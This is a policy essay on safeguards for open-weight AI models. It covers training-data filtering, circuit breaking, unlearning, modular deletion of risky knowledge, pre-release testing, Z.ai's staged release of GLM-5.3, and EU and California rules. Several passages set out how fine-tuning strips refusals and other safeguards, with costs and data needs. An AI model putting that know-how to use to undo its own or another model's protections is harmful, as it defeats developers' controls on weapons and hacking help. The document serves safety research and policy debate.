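A developer could avoid much of this dispute by publishing a model that is good at medicine and programming but can't help anyone make a weapon. Refusal training doesn't produce such a model, because the model keeps the knowledge and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Researchers have tried to keep models from learning dangerous material, to make safeguards harder to remove, and to confine risky knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete.

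### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training language models from scratch with and without text related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens.

Their filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents passed this check. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents. In another version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents during the last part of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

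The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could do well on the original test without knowing the biology, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On a harder version, where a model could not compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

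They also tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, adjusting their weights up to 10,000 times on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. A few hundred adjustments or fewer can usually undo those safeguards.

That is a big improvement, but the retraining took only 17 hours on two H200 chips. It would cost about $140 at the rental price Lambert assumed, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more rounds would add little to that. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The text they used came from a project that had spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

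The experiment also gave the imagined attacker only a small part of the missing text. If the removed documents were of average length, the strict filter took about 42 billion tokens out of the main stage of training, more than 250 times as much distinct text as the researchers put back. Much of it was harmless, so an attacker would not need it all, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if someone collected far more of the relevant part. Working with protein models, Maiwald and colleagues had the exact data that had been filtered out, and recovered the lost ability for less than $80.

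#### When the user supplies the knowledge

A filtered model can still use information given to it in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and included the relevant summary with each question. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

Someone who can give a model the right passage already has the information, so the model adds less. Much of a model's help to a novice seems to be in finding the right source, and filtering the training data removes some of that help. But a model connected to a search engine can look for the passage itself, and a trained biologist may already have the papers and want help applying them.

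#### How far the result extends

These models were small and had no chat training. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. The questions also tested knowledge of facts, not the ability to plan or correct an experiment.

Other developers have had less success. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic models. On a test of harmful knowledge, this cut the models' advantage over random guessing by a third, without harming useful abilities. For example, a model that scored 40% where guessing would score 25% would drop to 35%. OpenAI found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Filtering clearly can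 work, but a developer's statement that it filtered its data does not show that its model lacks dangerous knowledge.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Few people who use a model to write emails or software will notice that it has little information about how viruses spread between species, but vaccine researchers will.

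Filtering training data does much less to change how a model behaves. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that rudeness, or willingness to help a criminal, does not depend on any particular fact that a filter could remove.

Hacking is difficult to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A programmer fixing a crash and someone writing an exploit both start by working out which input caused the crash and what the program did to the computer's memory. A filter strict enough to remove this knowledge would probably make the model much worse at programming, one of the main reasons people download large open models. Casper and colleagues regard the effect of filtering on such closely linked skills as an open question.

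A model's hacking ability can also grow after pre-training. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its improvement came from later training. The jump in complete exploits between the two models therefore did not come from new pre-training text that a filter could have removed. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but says its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

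A developer could leave such exercises out and test for exploit-writing during training. Someone with the weights could then try to train the model on those exercises, but that takes far more skill than removing refusals. When OpenAI's own researchers tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking, it barely improved, so leaving the exercises out may give some protection against all but the best-equipped attackers.

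### Making safeguards harder to remove

Some developers add protection after pre-training. Circuit breaking trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal calculations and it can't produce a useful answer. Unlearning methods try to erase knowledge from the model. Researchers also attack a model during training so that it learns to withstand later retraining.

These methods often seem to work until someone changes the weights. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, circuit breaking did as well as filtering on ordinary tests and was better at stopping a model from using dangerous text in the prompt. But its effect quickly disappeared when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after the same retraining. A company could therefore remove circuit breaking's protection by accident while adapting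 a model to its own documents.

Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that the usual tests can make a safeguard look more durable than it is. If a safeguard withstands a few weak attacks, the developer has little evidence that it will withstand others.

Combining circuit breaking with filtering worked better than either alone, but no safeguard O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied it with relevant text. Casper and colleagues expect that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard. If they are right, the realistic aim is to make safeguards require a lot of retraining and data to remove. This would stop some criminals, but only until a capable group removes the safeguards and publishes the altered model.

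### Keeping risky knowledge in a separate part

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that the software company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. For each risky subject, GRAM adds a small group of extra units, called a module, to every layer of the network. When the model trains on virology, for example, the virology module changes more than the rest of the network, and sometimes only the module changes. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in that module, which the developer can delete.

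The researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on ordinary text plus four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a subject's module removed the model's knowledge of it almost as well as never training on that subject, and the model resisted hostile retraining about as well. After an unlearning method tested for comparison, the model recovered nearly all its knowledge.

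GRAM's main advantage is that it costs less than filtering. Four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and a developer using filtering would have to train a separate model for each one. A company could give a vaccine laboratory the version with virology and publish the version without it. This would also remove one commercial objection to filtering, because the company could still sell the full model to customers it had checked.

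GRAM may also work better than filtering when labels are imperfect, as they will be because nobody can label trillions of tokens without mistakes. When the researchers removed the labels from half the data, GRAM isolated the risky subjects better.

The evidence is preliminary. The largest model tested had 5 billion weights, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text on each subject, so nobody knows whether deleting the cybersecurity module would stop a model from writing an exploit. They also have not worked out how to give such a model chat training. If hacking skill develops during that later training, as it did in GLM-5.3, it might not stay inside the module.

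Their measure can also make the results for large models sound too reassuring. It compares each model with an equally large one trained on everything, and by that standard, removal works better as models grow. But the larger models still know more about the deleted subjects than the smaller ones do, so they could still give an attacker more help.

A simpler technique, which adds the risky knowledge afterwards as a small set of extra weights, did about as well as GRAM in most of the tests. For an open release, both techniques depend on the developer never publishing the risky part. The released model could probably still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, as filtered models can.

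### Testing for the worst case

Since none of these methods is dependable, a developer needs to find out what an attacker could get from the finished weights. Tse and colleagues call for pre-release tests in which experts retrain the model for harmful purposes, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They also recommend testing again whenever the developer significantly changes the model's data, training or tools.

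Zhang argues that such tests mean little unless the developer first specifies the attacker. A model that is harmless in the hands of a beginner with a laptop might be dangerous in the hands of a trained team with a year to work on it. Zhang proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Companies could then compare results, and readers could see which attackers a test had left out.

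David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang reports that in the same month Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could keep monitoring Opus 4.6 after releasing it, but a developer that publishes weights must decide under the same uncertainty without being able to monitor the model afterwards.

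At present the developer usually makes that decision alone. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI judged gpt-oss under its own rules and without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Developers can also release a model in stages. They might give vetted security firms access first, then offer an API, and publish the weights last. Each stage can reveal a problem while the developer can still change its plans.

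Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026, gave selected security partners access, and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. It released them on 28 August. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quoted Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Wagner's praise is not disinterested, since Concordia AI later wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, but the delay did set a precedent.

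The delay gave defenders some time and Z.ai a chance to test the model. Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. It planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. Axios reported that Z.ai had acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model after release.

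Fasano and colleagues tested the refusal training after the release and found it weak. So the two weeks of testing did not make the model hard to misuse, though Z.ai may have fixed other problems that outsiders never saw.

The delay also did not cover the whole model family. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, under a licence that allows almost any use, while the full model's weights were still unpublished. Anthropic later used GLM-5.3 Flash for its $20.40 browser attack.

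The full model's licence requires a security review only for organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer GLM-5.3 as a service to others, according to IT Home's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This may put some pressure on the largest cloud companies, but a small hosting business needs no review, even if its customers are criminals.

By early September, Hugging Face's page for the model showed 410,074 downloads over the previous month, along with 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. Some people will have downloaded it more than once, but a recall was already impossible.

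A delay protects people only if they use the time to prepare, or if the developer is willing to cancel the release. Z.ai's two-week delay was too short for most users to install fixes, and the company has not said what result would have made it keep the weights private.

### Three proposed rules

Z.ai chose the length of its delay and judged the results itself. Several proposals would replace this kind of private decision with a common standard:

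| Proposal | Models covered | If a model seems dangerous | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests (Amodei) | All sufficiently capable models, open and closed | Not specified | Binding |
| Tiered release (Özcan and colleagues) | Open models, with stricter conditions for stronger ones | More safeguards, or weights for verified users only | Voluntary at first, binding later |
| Risk zones (Tse and colleagues) | Open models near the frontier | Restricted release, or none | Voluntary |

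David Sacks called mandatory testing "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for long queues. He objected that models would have to wait in line for approval and that China would not accept the same limits (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Sacks and other critics also fear such rules would protect the largest companies.

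The queue is a real problem, but a deadline of, say, 30 days could limit it and let developers plan for the wait. It is harder to avoid protecting large companies, because a fixed testing cost burdens a small laboratory more. Limiting the rule to the most capable models would help, since few small laboratories can train them.

Özcan and colleagues' tiers would leave most open models unrestricted and place conditions on the strongest. In the top tier, only verified users with an approved purpose might get the weights. This would preserve much of the value for researchers, but the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model shows how easily one recipient can defeat the restriction by sharing the weights. Letting researchers work with the weights on the developer's computers would be safer.

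#### The November 2026 framework

The most detailed proposal for open models, by Tse and colleagues, sorts each model into a green, yellow or red zone. Under this proposal, a developer can publish a green model after ordinary safety checks, should release a yellow one in stages or to a restricted group, and should suspend the release of a red one.

The boundaries depend on four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after a bad actor retrains it, and how well society could withstand the harm. An ability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open model than in a closed one, because an open model's developer can't add protection later. This principle is sensible and stricter than the usual practice of testing the model as released.

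The framework relies on an overall judgement and sets no threshold for the four factors combined, so a cautious reviewer and an optimistic one could put the same model in different zones. Under the framework, the answer also depends on how resilient the society receiving the model is. But anyone in the world can download published weights, so good DNA screening in one country does not make the release safe in another.

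In the yellow zone, staging limits the risk only until the last stage, when everybody gets the weights. A yellow model should therefore stay restricted until something has made it green. For example, the software it can attack may have been repaired, or someone else may have released an equally capable model. The framework cites GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but does not show that anything had made the model green by 28 August. Z.ai helped to write the framework, so an outside assessment of that case would be more convincing.

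### What the law requires

European law is more demanding. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. It excuses open models from much of the documentation unless they pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". Developers of models that pose such a risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties come from the Act itself. The Act's Code of Practice, to which Tse and colleagues attribute them, is a voluntary way of showing compliance.

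The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10 trillion trillion calculations. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, a strong open model, took about 5.8 trillion trillion, which is below the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk for other reasons. Someone who changes a model substantially may become responsible for it as a new provider.

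The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, though this would not affect copies already downloaded. The Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

In the United States, the main law is California's SB 53. It applies to developers that use more than 100 trillion trillion calculations to train a model, ten times the European figure, and its strictest rules apply to those with revenue above $500 million. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. Each company writes its own plan, and California can fine it up to $1 million for breaking that plan. By Epoch's rough estimate, even GPT-5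 would fall below the computing threshold.

Zhang concludes that governments have so far mostly required developers to disclose what they do, and have no clear procedure for stopping a dangerous open release.

### Who would test a foreign model?

A testing rule works best on companies with business or assets in the country that made the rule. The AI Act covers foreign developers who offer models in the EU, so the Commission could fine a Chinese company that sells its services there. The Commission has much less power over a company that only posts weights online.

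Governments could instead put the duty on the websites that distribute models. Hugging Face is an American company, and a law could forbid it to host a large model without a test certificate. Tse and colleagues consider such platforms one of the main remaining points of control. Such a law would stop casual users and most businesses from getting uncertified models but, like an American export control, it would not stop a Chinese site such as ModelScope from offering a Chinese model.

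Testers don't always need legal power to test a model before its weights are published. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published the results of their hacking tests on 23 July, before that deadline. But for GLM-5.2, CAISI finished its assessment 22 days after the weights were public, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 came 20 days after that model's weights.

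The early test of K3 was useful to defenders, but it was limited. The way Moonshot hosted the model allowed the two agencies to run only some of their tests, and they based K3's overall hacking score on just one of them. Without the weights, they could not see what K3 would do after hostile retraining. Running that kind of worst-case test on a foreign model before release requires the developer's cooperation, and a Chinese company may be unwilling to give an unreleased model to the American government.

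China's government is better placed to require such a test of a Chinese model. Each country could test its own companies' models by an agreed method and share the results. Other governments would have to trust those results at first, but they could check them once the weights were public. If a country had passed a dangerous model, they would be less likely to believe its next results.

Sacks is right that nobody can assume China will accept American rules. But Z.ai's delay and DeepSeek's December policy show that some Chinese developers will limit themselves, though neither company has given an outsider the power to stop a release.
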